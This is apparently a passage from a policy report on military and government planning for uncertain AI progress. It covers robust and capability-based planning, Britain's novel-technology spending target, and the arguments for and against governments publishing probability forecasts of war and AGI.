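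Planners who use robust decision making look for a force that does acceptably well in many futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. They test a plan against many combinations of assumptions, find the ones in which it fails, and revise the plan. If the ministry could tolerate any loss up to 4, only the mixed force would pass, and if the limit were 2, no force would. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) traces this family of methods to the early and mid-2000s and notes its influence on American defence planning, bank supervision and Dutch flood protection.

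Capability-based planning begins with what a force must be able to do. For example, officials ask for the ability to track a submarine across the North Atlantic rather than for a number of frigates. They can then compare crewed and uncrewed ways of doing it. This is useful early in a programme, when a requirement for a "ship" may already assume a crew. Officials must still pick a design eventually, and they then face the choice in the loss table again.

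### A trial of the method on AI emergencies

Mengesha and colleagues applied capability-based planning to national emergencies caused by AI, not to buying weapons, but they describe the procedure in enough detail for readers to see what a defence ministry could take from it.

They began with four classes of danger: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats involving AI, and cyber threats involving AI. For each class they chose three yes-or-no features and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. In the cyber class, the features were whether somebody intended the outcome, whether few or many people had the capability, and whether a human had to approve the decisive action. They sought varied scenarios rather than likely ones. An American list of emergency capabilities had been skewed because twelve of the fifteen scenarios behind it concerned terrorism.

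Next they defined 65 capabilities, each consisting of an action and a target, such as containing an AI system already in use. For each capability in each scenario, raters judged whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then rated its effectiveness and its harmful side effects on three-point scales, writing down their reasons before the scores.

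A government's priorities then depend on which ratings it counts.

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No regret | Helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | Changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | Helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | Helps at least partly and has no substitute |
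| Worst case | Is load-bearing in a scenario that threatens human existence |

A capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it meets the rule. In the pilot, the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules. Under the "decisive only" rule, mobilising institutions scored just 4%, and containing AI systems already in use ranked first with 32%.

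Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the rankings hold up in a full study, a government could act before settling its attitude to risk. That would be the same kind of agreement as in the 30% to 62.5% band. But some of the agreement comes from how they wrote the rules. A capability that helps only partly is acceptable under four of the five rules, and the ranking changed markedly under the fifth, which is stricter.

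Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government that lacked one of those 12 might fail completely. Military purchases can depend on each other in the same way. An uncrewed submarine is of little use without secure communications, trained maintainers and legal authority to operate, so a ministry that bought the vessel and postponed the rest might have no hedge.

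The method ranks priorities but doesn't produce a budget. A full study would need thousands of expert judgements, which Mengesha and colleagues hope language models might eventually help to supply. They also acknowledge that the method shows what a government should be able to do, but not when to invest in it. A navy's decision whether to order a crewed boat this year or wait is mainly about timing.

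### The objection from deep uncertainty

Some critics object to assigning p any value at all. In *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist Gunitsky (2026) criticises the odds that AI executives and researchers have given for AI destroying humanity, many of them between 10% and 25%. He distinguishes risk, where the distribution of outcomes is known, from uncertainty, where nobody can construct a distribution because there are no past cases. Treating uncertainty like lottery odds, he writes, "creates an illusion of precision".

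Dillow (2026), in *On ambiguity*, traces the distinction to the economist Frank Knight, who drew it in 1921. He also recalls that Daniel Ellsberg found in a 1961 straw poll of friends that people prefer to bet on a bag with known proportions of coloured balls than on one with unknown proportions. If the known bag is half red and half black, many people would rather bet on it whichever colour they must bet on. No single probability can explain both choices, because red and black would each have to be less than 50% likely in the unknown bag. People who choose this way are either making a mistake or treating ignorance as bad in itself. A minister who treats ignorance as bad in itself will pay more for a mixed force than the expected losses justify.

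Gunitsky objects to forecasts of human extinction, which has no past cases. Forecasters of AI capability and of war have some record to draw on, though it is thin for wars between great powers. His objection is therefore weaker for a question about uncrewed patrols in 2030 than for one about a great-power war after AGI. He also accepts percentages as expressions of subjective confidence, as long as everyone understands them that way. The 20% and 50% in these calculations express subjective confidence.

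The usual reply to the objection is that planners cannot avoid probabilities, because they have to decide which scenarios to fund. Britain, for example, does not prepare for a war with Norway, and it did not need a statistical model to rule one out. Mengesha and colleagues likewise admit that, although their method gives every scenario the same weight, the choice of scenarios becomes an "implicit weighting".

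Suppose a ministry uses the loss table to test the three forces against five scenarios, and AI is fast in three of them. The average losses are 6 for the crewed force, 3.2 for the autonomous and 3 for the mixed, so the mixed force has the lowest average loss. If an official replaces one slow scenario with a fast one, the averages become 8, 1.6 and 3, and the autonomous force does best. The swap raises the implied probability of fast AI from 60% to 80%, though the official never stated a probability. Mengesha and colleagues' scenarios have a related problem, because they fit rapid AI progress better than slow progress.

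The reply proves less than its supporters sometimes think. Buying a mixed force does not reveal a ministry's probability estimate, because the ministry may believe any figure from 30% to 62.5%, or may just fear the worst loss. Having to act as if p were 40% also does not give a planner any knowledge about AI.

A ministry can use a range of estimates. If every credible estimate lies between 35% and 60%, officials can buy the mixed force in the table without resolving the disagreement. If the estimates run from 11% to 61%, like the average interval in the AIR-10 exercise, the range crosses the lower threshold and the choice of force depends on the forecast again. The ministry could then pay for better evidence, look for a cheaper way to combine the two forces, or delay part of the order.

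### Reviews tied to events

In RAND's review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues also favour preparing for several futures over optimising for one date. They compare AGI to a crisis over Taiwan or an attack on the scale of 9/11. Governments prepare for such events because they are plausible and serious, without first agreeing how likely they are. Most of the review's advice is for American policymakers in general, but four of its recommendations apply directly to military equipment.

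Governments should separate investments that are useful whenever AGI arrives from those that make sense only if it comes early or only if it comes late. Technical staff who can evaluate AI systems are useful whenever it arrives, as are test ranges and secure data links for a navy. Ordering a fully autonomous fleet makes sense only if AGI comes early, while ordering a crewed fleet with no room for modification makes sense only if it comes late.

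Planners should also choose events that will make them reconsider. Sarma and colleagues propose two examples: AI systems that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Either would call for revising plans that assume slow progress. The first may be close. At its current pace, METR's 50% time horizon would reach two working weeks around March 2027. It is unclear whether that would count, because the review doesn't specify a success rate or a number of weeks.

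The review also warns against treating such indicators as trip wires for an automatic response. AI has already passed many tests that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically. The two pieces of advice are compatible if an event triggers a reassessment rather than a purchase. But a reassessment is easy to ignore if it has no deadline and isn't tied to a decision. A ministry could commit in advance to reopening the design of the later submarines within six months of an uncrewed patrol that meets set criteria, while leaving the outcome open.

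The timing of a response should depend on its purpose. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to begin once a capability has been demonstrated, without waiting for widespread use, and support for research to continue regardless of the forecasts. By this reasoning, a navy should start working on defences against uncrewed submarines when a rival demonstrates one, but it need not replace its own crewed submarines until it has evidence that the technology is reliable.

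Finally, they recommend conditional forecasts tied to decisions. A minister who is told that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular decision would change it. It would be more useful to estimate how likely an uncrewed vessel is to complete its mission by 2032 if the ministry funds two prototypes now, and how likely if it funds none.

### Early dates or a wide range of dates

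Planners who accept all this advice must still decide how much effort to devote to the possibility that very capable AI arrives within a few years. Sarma and colleagues argue that preparing too late would be worse than preparing too early. If such AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, the damage could be severe. If they prepare in the 2020s and it arrives in 2050, they will have trained staff and built testing facilities sooner than necessary, but both will remain useful.

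Planners have other reasons to concentrate on early dates. They know far more about the companies, adversaries and weapons of 2028 than about those of 2040, so they can prepare more precisely for the earlier date. A ministry that prepares for an early date still has time to adjust if advanced AI arrives later, but it may not have time if AI arrives sooner than it planned for. Work done for an early date also tends to remain useful later, and the reverse is less often true.

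One reason to plan for a wide range of arrival dates is that even forecasters who expect advanced AI early are unsure when it will come. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but his 80% range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. His figures implied a 28% chance of arrival before the end of the current American presidential term, 35% during the next one and 37% later. On those figures, a government that planned only for the most likely period would have a 63% chance of planning for the wrong one.

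Long projects can also be worth starting even if there is a substantial risk that AI will overtake them. Suppose a programme to train naval engineers takes five years to produce benefits, and there is a 20% chance that AI makes it pointless before then. The programme keeps 80% of the expected value it would have without that risk. If it was clearly better than the alternatives before accounting for AI, it probably still is. Over a longer period, the leading AI companies, the supply of chips and the most threatening adversary may all change, so equipment designed around today's AI products could become outdated.

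Sarma and colleagues add that preparing for early dates takes money and people that governments could use for present problems, and that the argument from unequal losses can justify almost any precaution if taken far enough. They also suggest that plans for hard scenarios often work well in easier ones. This is true of staff and testing facilities but not of whole fleets, since the force that suits fast AI has a loss of 8 in the loss table if AI is slow.

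For armed forces, the risk of war complicates the argument for planning for early dates. A war may come before the technology works, and a force that gave up crews and ammunition to prepare for early AI would enter it weaker. Sensible early preparations shorten the time between a successful demonstration and a working force. Examples include spare electrical power in a new hull, contracts that allow the navy to change later vessels, and people trained to test autonomous systems. These cost little compared with a fleet and keep most of their value if AI is late.

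### Britain's 10% as a hedge

The British government has made one explicit hedge, a promise in March 2025 to spend at least 10% of the defence equipment budget on novel technologies. Army Technology observed at the time that it was unclear what would count, and it remained unclear for more than a year. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Equipment* (2025), a written answer to Parliament that December, said the scope was still under consideration. Asked whether programmes older than the promise would count, the ministry pointed to the coming investment plan in another answer, *Defence Equipment* (2026). In May the Ministry of Defence (2026) said the plan would settle the definition.

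In the plan, the Ministry of Defence declared the target met, at 12% of equipment procurement in 2026/27 rising to 16% in 2029/30.

| Category | 2026/27 | 2029/30 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and autonomy | £380m | £1.3bn | £3.6bn |
| Uncrewed systems | £330m | £160m | £1.1bn |
| Novel weapons | £280m | £350m | £1.3bn |
| Cyber | £150m | £190m | £0.8bn |
| Space | £30m | £200m | £0.4bn |
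| Other | £910m | £1.1bn | £3.9bn |
| Total | £2.1bn | £3.2bn | £11.0bn |

The largest category over the four years is "other". The ministry named areas "such as" AI, quantum technology and directed-energy weapons, but it gave no rule for which programmes qualify and did not separate new programmes from those that existed before the promise. If only AI, autonomy and uncrewed systems counted, the share would be about 4% in 2026/27 and 7% in 2029/30. This narrower share is a better measure of a hedge against fast AI, because spending on satellites or lasers may be worthwhile however AI develops.

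The amount committed also depends on which budget the percentage applies to. A UK government announcement described the commitment as at least 10% of the ministry's budget, which is also what Keith Dear recommended to the House of Commons Defence Committee. Ten per cent would be £6.8bn in 2026/27, more than three times the planned £2.1bn.

Whether 10% is the right size depends on what the money allows the forces to do later. Suppose the ministry in the loss table buys the crewed force and pays 1 unit for a small autonomous branch. If AI is fast, it can expand the branch in time to cut the loss from 10 to 5. The total loss is then 1 if AI is slow and 6 if it is fast, so the expected loss is 1 + 5p, where p is the probability that AI is fast. This is the best choice when p is between 20% and 40%. But if the branch can expand only slowly and cuts the loss from 10 to 8, buying it is never the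 best choice. The crewed force alone does better when p is below 50%, and the mixed force does better than both when p is above 50%.

By that standard, the most valuable parts of the plan are those that give the forces experience to build on. The ministry aims to have a prototype uncrewed missile ship and very large uncrewed submarines in service, and an autonomous fighter demonstrator flying, by 2030. It is also raising its central contingency from 1.2% of the budget in 2026/27 to at least 5% by 2035. That money would help pay for a rapid expansion, unless inflation and cost overruns had already absorbed it.

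A spending target cannot show whether these projects work, because officials under pressure to reach 10% can raise the percentage by relabelling an existing programme or buying a drone that nobody knows how to maintain. The ministry has promised Parliament a first annual update on the plan by July 2027. In it, the ministry could report how many days uncrewed vessels spent at sea without help, how often they failed, and how long industry would need to build twenty more.

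## Whether governments should publish their estimates

A ministry can act on a forecast without publishing it, but at the February hearing Keith Dear demanded that the government and the armed forces state what they expect of AI. No defence ministry appears to have answered with a number, and none is known to have published a probability that AGI, under any definition, will exist by a stated date. Governments do publish estimates of other dangers, and their intelligence services have argued about percentages since the 1950s.

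### What governments publish now

Intelligence analysts usually give probabilities in words, which can mean different things to different people. Sherman Kent, who shaped the CIA's early estimates, discovered this in 1951, after he and his colleagues had written that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". He asked them what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

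British and American officials now tie each probability term, such as "likely", to a range of percentages. The UK government credits Defence Intelligence with the first common British scale, in the early 2000s. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the current one. American analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees the country's intelligence agencies.

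| Probability | British term | American term |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Remote chance | Almost no chance |
| 10% | Highly unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 20% | Highly unlikely | Very unlikely or unlikely |
| 30% | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 40% | Realistic possibility | Unlikely |
| 50% | None | Roughly even chance |
| 70% | Likely or probable | Likely or probable |
| 90% | Highly likely | Very likely |
| 97% | Almost certain | Almost certain |

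The two allies use different terms for a 40% chance. The British scale has no term for an even chance, because "realistic possibility" stops just short of 50% and "likely" starts at about 55%. Using words instead of numbers also hides important changes. Dear's estimate of the chance of a major war rose from 10% to 20%, but both figures are "highly unlikely" on the British scale.

The UK government prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% might look more precise than it is. Its analysts also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, according to the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis and how fast the situation is changing. Confidence is separate from likelihood. An analyst can put the chance of war at 20% with low confidence, meaning that the next good piece of evidence could change the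 figure a lot. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusing readers.

The British government comes closest to publishing numerical forecasts in its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared on 14 July. It covers 95 risks, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For most of them, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and place its likelihood in one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25%, and above 25%. For instance, they put the likelihood of a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen at 5–25% over five years.

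The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* gives forecasts with an event, a period and a range, but the periods differ. It assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years and malicious acts over two, then plots both on the same chart. This common scale does not quite allow the "like-for-like comparison" that the register claims. A likelihood of 5–25% over five years is an annual risk of about 1% to 6%, while the same band over two years is about 3% to 13%.

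The 2026 guide is less precise about wars. It names three scenarios, but places none of them on the chart: a conventional attack on the UK or its overseas territories, an attack on a NATO ally or deployed British forces, and an attack on a country outside NATO that needs British help. The public could see more a year earlier. *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025), from BCI, a professional body for business continuity, lists an attack on a partner outside NATO among the most likely risks of moderate impact, alongside terrorist attacks in public places. The 2025 register plotted those terrorist attacks in its top likelihood band, so officials apparently thought an attack on such a partner had a better than 25% chance of happening within two years.

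AI has no likelihood band of its own in the UK government's risk register. The *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition explains that the government removed "chronic" risks, which do their damage gradually, from the register, and it discusses AI among them. A separate *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The July edition still classes AI as a chronic risk and treats it mainly as something that worsens other dangers, such as cyber attacks.

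Mengesha and colleagues object that the rules of the underlying assessment exclude advanced AI. Officials leave out emerging risks that are more than two years away, or that they expect less than once in 100,000 years. The time limit matters much more than the probability threshold, because few forecasters would put the chance of a serious AI emergency below one in 100,000 a year, but many would expect it after 2028. Under these rules, the register could not include a forecast of AGI by 2033 even if every official involved believed it.

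Governments collect such forecasts in private. Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting site for British officials, opened in 2020. *The Economist* reported a year later that about 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts on it, using only public information. American intelligence agencies set up an experimental prediction market in 2010. Officials could use either platform to answer a question about uncrewed submarines, but the public would not see the forecast.

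### What numbers add to words

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried using percentages in the 1970s. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) traces the idea to two generals who thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could too. From January 1976, analysts added percentages to the judgements in selected reports, along with a letter from A to C to show their confidence in the sources. The agency then surveyed 750 readers. Of the 128 who replied, most liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. In July the DIA began putting percentages on every major judgement in one series of reports, and it continued until at least August 1977.

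The practice then faded. Marchio thinks this was mainly because the senior officials who had pushed for it left. Interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence in 1977 also showed little demand for numbers. Some analysts worried that a percentage made a hunch look more precise than it was. The trial could not settle this, because the agency had asked readers whether they liked the numbers, but nobody consistently checked whether the numbers were right.

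Jeffrey Friedman and four colleagues tested the effect of rounding forecasts in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018). They took 888,328 forecasts from the IARPA tournament, rounded each percentage to a single value for its verbal category, and compared the accuracy before and after. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, including when the categories were those that American analysts have to use. The result did not depend on extreme probabilities or on questions with short deadlines. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy because they had been making finer distinctions.

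The size of the loss is easy to estimate. If a forecaster's true probability is p and she reports the middle of a category, q, her expected Brier score rises by (p − q)². When her forecasts are spread evenly across a category of width w, the average rise is:

w²/12

The American "unlikely" runs from 20% to 45%, so w is 0.25 and the average rise in the score is about 0.005. An event with a 32.5% chance has an expected score of about 0.22 even when the forecast is perfect, so rounding makes the score roughly 2% worse. The loss is small, but avoiding it takes no extra work when the analyst already has a figure in mind.

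The Brier score misses most of the harm done by rounding forecasts of rare events into words. "Remote chance" covers both a 0.1% risk and a 5% risk. Merging them barely changes the score, yet a minister would treat a war with a one-in-twenty chance differently from one with a one-in-a-thousand chance. Rounding also does harm when a decision depends on a threshold. In the illustrative loss table, the choice between the crewed and the mixed force depended on whether fast AI was more than 30% likely. The British "unlikely" runs from about 25% to 35%, so a minister who heard only the word would not know which force to buy.

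Friedman also studied how numbers affect the people who read and write them. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), which he wrote with Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser, describes survey experiments in which national security professionals considered risky proposals. Some participants read the chances in words and others in numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky action and more interested in gathering further information, although critics had expected numbers to make leaders rash.

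The same experiments support the sceptics on another point. When participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, giving numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate. A ministry therefore has good reason to give ministers numbers, but less reason to collect them from officials who have had no training or feedback. The experiments also relied on survey answers about imagined operations, and no government has run a comparable test on real decisions.

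A practitioner writing for The Cipher Brief finds the American scale cumbersome because much of the best analysis reaches its reader by email or phone. The writer says analysts have argued in meetings over "likely" and "very likely" when the customer needed to know only that something was "likely, and more than probable". The official scale treats "likely" and "probable" as equivalent. The complaint about speed is fair, but an analyst on the phone can say "about 70%" as quickly as "likely".

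### Dear's numbers of 2024

Dear followed his own advice in *Exploring the Future Operating Environment*, a discussion paper for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. He described war between 2035 and 2050 and put his personal probability in brackets after some of the claims. He gave nine of these probabilities, all in the first six of the paper's thirteen pages, and each would be hard to judge in 2050.

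| Claim | Dear's figure | Date | What a judge would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| More progress by 2035 than in all earlier history | 60% | 2035 | A measure of progress |
| States no longer depend on people to create wealth or enlarge their forces | 40% | 2050 | A test of dependence |
| AI systems research, invent and build better than people | 70% | Implied, 2050 | The fields, and the people to compare with |
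| Many civil wars continue, with moral demand for machines to intervene | 90% | None | A number for "many" and a test of demand |
| Rich countries depend less on developing ones than in 2024 | 55% | None | A measure, such as a share of imports |
| A "knock-out blow" in war remains an illusion | 90% | None | A definition of such a blow |
| AI remains the servant of people | 95% | None | Evidence that would count as mastery |

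The claim about civil wars would be the easiest to fix. Researchers at Uppsala University count armed conflicts every year, so Dear could have forecast that they would record at least twenty civil wars in each year from 2035 to 2050. He would have had to drop the demand for machine intervention or forecast it separately. The claim that AI will remain a servant would be much harder to fix, because people who had lost control of an AI system might not agree that they had.

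The claims a judge could score are elsewhere in the paper. Dear quotes Metaculus forecasts that put a weak form of AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2032, and links to questions with written resolution criteria. He also says that companies will cut the cost of reaching orbit to $10 a kilogram in the 2020s. Because this claim has a unit and a deadline, anyone will be able to check it at the end of 2029, but he gives it no probability. He also gives no probability for the claim most relevant to a navy, that by 2050 military systems will have long been fully uncrewed.

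His words and numbers do not always match either. He says the knock-out blow is "almost certain" to remain an illusion and puts the probability at 90%, but both governments reserve that phrase for 95% or more. He calls the change in rich countries' dependence "possible" at 55%, which both governments would call likely.

Probabilities in brackets can still help readers judge how seriously to take a claim, even when they cannot be scored for lack of resolution criteria. Dear writes that the link between a country's population and its power "will be broken", which on its own sounds certain. The 40% just before it shows that he thought the change less likely than not.

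### Why publish

Publishing forecasts lets the public hold officials to account later. If the Ministry of Defence had stated in 2026 that an uncrewed vessel had a 30% chance of completing a certain mission by 2029, MPs could ask in 2029 how the forecast had turned out and what the ministry had bought because of it. One result would prove little, so the ministry would need to publish dozens of forecasts with short deadlines. Officials who expect scrutiny may be tempted to keep their estimates near 50%. The Brier score penalises such hedging over time, and ODNI already tells American analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong.

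Publication also lets outsiders correct mistakes. Dear, for example, reports that AI researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, "down thirteen years from 2060". Thirteen years before 2060 is 2047, which is the figure the survey produced. The error matters because Dear uses the 2040 date to place human-level AI in the first five years of the period he is describing. Any reader can find the error by subtracting, but if the paper had been classified, only a few officials would have had the chance.

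Ministers accept this argument for other risks. Pat McFadden, then the minister responsible, wrote in his foreword to the 2025 register that transparency means "people can scrutinise our assessments, challenging us to do things differently when needed". But Mengesha and colleagues point out that although pandemic influenza was at the top of the register from 2008 to 2020, the preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms. Outsiders had twelve years to object, but they could see from the likelihood band only how likely the government thought a pandemic was, not what it assumed about the disease. An AI forecast published without its assumptions would be just as hard to correct.

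The third benefit is that departments could compare their forecasts. One department may be hiring people for jobs that another expects AI to do within five years, and neither will notice if both describe their expectations in general terms. If every department answered the same dated question, the disagreement would be obvious. But this doesn't require publication. Officials from many departments already forecast on Cosmic Bazaar, and a minister could ask to see their answers side by side.

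### Why keep the numbers secret

A published estimate can reveal intelligence. If the ministry raised its public estimate of a Russian attack from 10% to 40% in a month, the odds would rise sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3. Russia could infer that the ministry had found evidence it considered six times as likely to appear if an attack was coming as if it was not, and would start looking for the source. The British government already takes precautions against such leaks. It kept malicious drone incidents in the 2025 register but removed their chart, and it groups its most sensitive risks together and publishes only their average scores. Averaging protects secrets but hides how much the risks differ. Two scenarios scored 1 and 5 have an average of 3, so readers see a likelihood of 1–5% when one of the two is above 25%.

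The objection that publishing forecasts gives information to rivals is strong for war but weaker for AI. Most evidence about AI progress comes from companies, academics and public tests, so a forecast based on it reveals little that a rival doesn't already know. The exceptions are forecasts about secret programmes or about when a particular British system will be ready.

Dear worries that announcing a date for readiness could give an adversary a reason to strike first, and an official forecast could do the same. If Washington published a 70% chance that AI would give it a decisive military advantage by 2031, leaders in Beijing who already feared preventive action might decide they had until 2030 to act. Governments already publish much of this kind of information, since their investment plans list the years when ships and aircraft will enter service. A forecast that an uncrewed boat from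 any navy will complete a patrol by 2032 adds very little to that. Forecasts of one country's advantage over another add a good deal, so the case for keeping them secret is sound.

Ministers may also press officials to change the estimate. A defence secretary who wants a bigger budget would welcome a high probability of war, and a chancellor would welcome a low one. Secrecy does not prevent this, because ministers can apply the same pressure in private with fewer witnesses. ODNI requires analysts to explain any change from an earlier judgement, and it has an ombudsman for complaints about political interference. If the ministry published its forecasts and explained each change, a politically convenient change before a budget would be easier to spot. Britain faced a similar problem with its official economic and budget forecasts. In 2010 ministers handed them to the new, independent Office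 for Budget Responsibility, partly because few people trusted the Treasury's own.

People may also misread the number. Some will hear "20%" as "no" and say the government was wrong if war comes. Others will see a headline about a one-in-five chance of war and panic. The risk register is easy to misread because its highest likelihood score means only "above 25%", and a worst-case scenario can look like a prediction. Better presentation reduces misreading. In an experiment published in 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked 223 volunteers to interpret sentences from the UN climate panel's reports. The volunteers took terms such as "very likely" to be much less extreme than the scientists intended, but came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range was printed beside the words. Keeping the estimates secret would not stop misreading, because the public would still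 hear "highly unlikely" and guess the number.

The hardest objection to assess is that publishing a forecast can change the event it predicts. If the British government announced a 40% chance of war with Russia, the Russian government might take it as a sign of hostile intent and arm faster. If a large government announced that AGI would probably arrive by 2030, its rivals might spend more on AI and bring the date forward. A warning can also prompt preparations that deter an attack, which makes the forecast look like a false alarm.

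Nobody has measured how large these effects are. Think tanks already publish alarming figures about war, with no visible consequences, but a government's figure would carry more weight because governments can act on what they believe. Officials could reduce the danger by publishing conditional forecasts, such as the chance of an attack if NATO does or does not reinforce a border. These make clear that the outcome depends on what people do, though they may also show an adversary which decisions to try to influence.

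### The market that lasted a day

The best-known attempt to publish official forecasts of war, the Policy Analysis Market, ended before trading began. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, was preparing the online exchange in 2003. Traders would have staked small amounts of real money on contracts tied to political, economic and military developments in eight Middle Eastern countries. Prices would have been public. If a contract that paid $1 when an event happened traded at 30 cents, officials and anyone else could have read the price as a probability of about 30%.

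The project's website gave a few examples of events people might trade on, including the assassination of Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of the Jordanian monarchy. On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference denouncing the scheme as betting on terrorism. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day. John Poindexter, the retired admiral whose office had sponsored it, soon resigned. He was already controversial because of the Iran–Contra affair and a surveillance programme he had run at DARPA.

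Critics objected that terrorists might profit by betting on their own attacks, or might place bets to mislead the authorities. Small stakes would have limited the profits, and a false price would have given better-informed traders a reason to bet against it, though with few traders the price might have been slow to correct. The exchange never opened, so neither objection was tested. Robin Hanson, an economist who had helped design it, later examined hundreds of press articles and found that the better-informed ones were more favourable. He had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is consistent with how quickly the exchange was cancelled, which left no time for anyone to examine the design.

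The episode is weak evidence that governments cannot publish forecasts of violence, though it is often cited as proof. The idea of making money from murder disgusted people, but a ministry that publishes its analysts' probabilities asks nobody to bet. The British government has published likelihood bands for terrorist attacks for years with little protest. The cancellation does show that an official forecast can fail politically before anyone has tested its accuracy. It also shows that the choice of questions matters, since two senators would not have held a press conference about an uncrewed vessel's endurance. The American intelligence agencies ran their later market internally, so any lesson they drew was a cautious one.

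### Between publication and secrecy

A government can get some of the benefits of publishing its forecasts by delaying their release. Officials could lodge dated forecasts with an outside body such as the National Audit Office, which checks how British departments spend money, and publish them after the deadlines had passed. Nobody could then alter a forecast in hindsight, and Parliament would eventually see a complete record, including the failures. The delay would remove most of the risk of exposing a source or showing an adversary when to attack, but it would also prevent outsiders from correcting an error before the ministry acted on it. For example, a mistaken assumption revealed in 2031 would come too late for the first SSN-AUKUS boat, which should be under construction by then.

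Officials can publish ranges immediately, and the risk register shows that they are willing to. Ranges suit dangers for which the evidence is secret or poor. But a wide range soon becomes useless over the periods that matter for equipment. A likelihood of 5–25% over five years becomes roughly 10–44% over ten if the risk stays constant. Ranges are also harder to score, although a judge can still check whether 5–25% of the events given that range happened. The ministry could use narrower ranges for AI than for war because it has less to keep secret about AI.

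Governments can also leave the numbers to independent forecasters. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) published dated forecasts on subjects most ministries avoid, with written criteria for each question. A team of Metaculus's professional forecasters gave a 19% chance of an air or naval incident with military casualties between the United States and China before 2028, and a 27% chance that Chinese troops would enter foreign or contested territory before then and fight there, with at least five deaths. They expected the United States to have armed uncrewed naval vessels in service by about September 2025, and China by about May 2026.

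Secrecy distorted even these forecasts. The team estimated the chance that each country would build neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, into the systems that control its nuclear weapons by 2028, with public evidence of it by 2038. They put it at 20% for the United States and 15% for China. One forecaster thought China was more likely to do this (70%) than the United States (60%), but that the public was much less likely to hear about it in China's case (15%) than in the United States' (35%). Multiplying these figures gives about 21% for the United States and 11% for China, so the country this forecaster thought more likely to build the system gets the lower forecast. A planner who used the published numbers as estimates of the capability itself would have ranked the two countries in the wrong order. Wehsener and colleagues also report that the forecasters struggled over a deadly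 clash between Indian and Chinese troops in 2020, because public sources did not establish which side of the border it happened on.

Officials with access to intelligence can answer the underlying question rather than its public version, and they may know things about weapons that outsiders never will. Outsiders are at little disadvantage in forecasting the general pace of AI, and some of them used to work in government. For example, former forecasters at the US National Intelligence Council produce the Stimson Center's *Top 10 Global Risks*, now in its ninth edition, and give each risk a probability. An independent forecast still can't show what a ministry believes, so the ministry would have to say whether its plans assume something different, and why.

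Finally, a government can show its estimates only to legislators. A parliamentary committee with security clearance could see the probabilities of war, question the people who produced them and compare them with the equipment plan. The public would have to trust the committee, because its members could not explain their concerns in open debate. Legislators can also require the government to publish part of an assessment. ODNI publishes its annual threat assessment because Congress required a worldwide threat report by law. Parliament could require a similar report covering a longer period.

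British ministers could start publishing estimates without any new law. In the promised annual update on the investment plan, they could give five or six dated probabilities for what uncrewed ships, submarines and aircraft will be able to do, based on public evidence and with the assumptions stated. In the same month, they could give a security-cleared committee their estimates of how likely war is and when British forces will be ready for one.

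## Arguments that AI will never do certain military tasks

A limit claim is a claim that AI will never do a stated task, which amounts to giving that task a probability of zero. At the House of Commons Defence Committee's February hearing, Mike Martin imagined an AI that studies an opponent's weapons, designs something to defeat them, has it 3D-printed and shipped to the front, and then runs it without any people. Keith Dear thought this could happen, but he told Martin that many in defence would reply, "No, that will never be true." If a limit claim were certainly true, it would be more useful to a planner than any forecast. For example, a navy that knew no machine could ever command a submarine would know that its submarines would always need crew quarters.

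### What waiting can settle

One successful patrol would refute the claim that no AI will ever command a submarine on patrol. No number of years without one would prove it, because the claim also covers every system built later. One success would confirm the opposite claim, that an AI will one day command such a patrol, but its supporters can answer every failure by saying that the day has not come yet.

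A deadline removes this imbalance. If one person says that AI will command a patrol before 2040 and another says that it won't, exactly one of them will be proved right by the start of 2040, provided they have agreed what counts and can find out what happened. The deadline also weakens the sceptic's claim, because being right about 2040 would show very little about 2060, when today's submarine designs will still be at sea.

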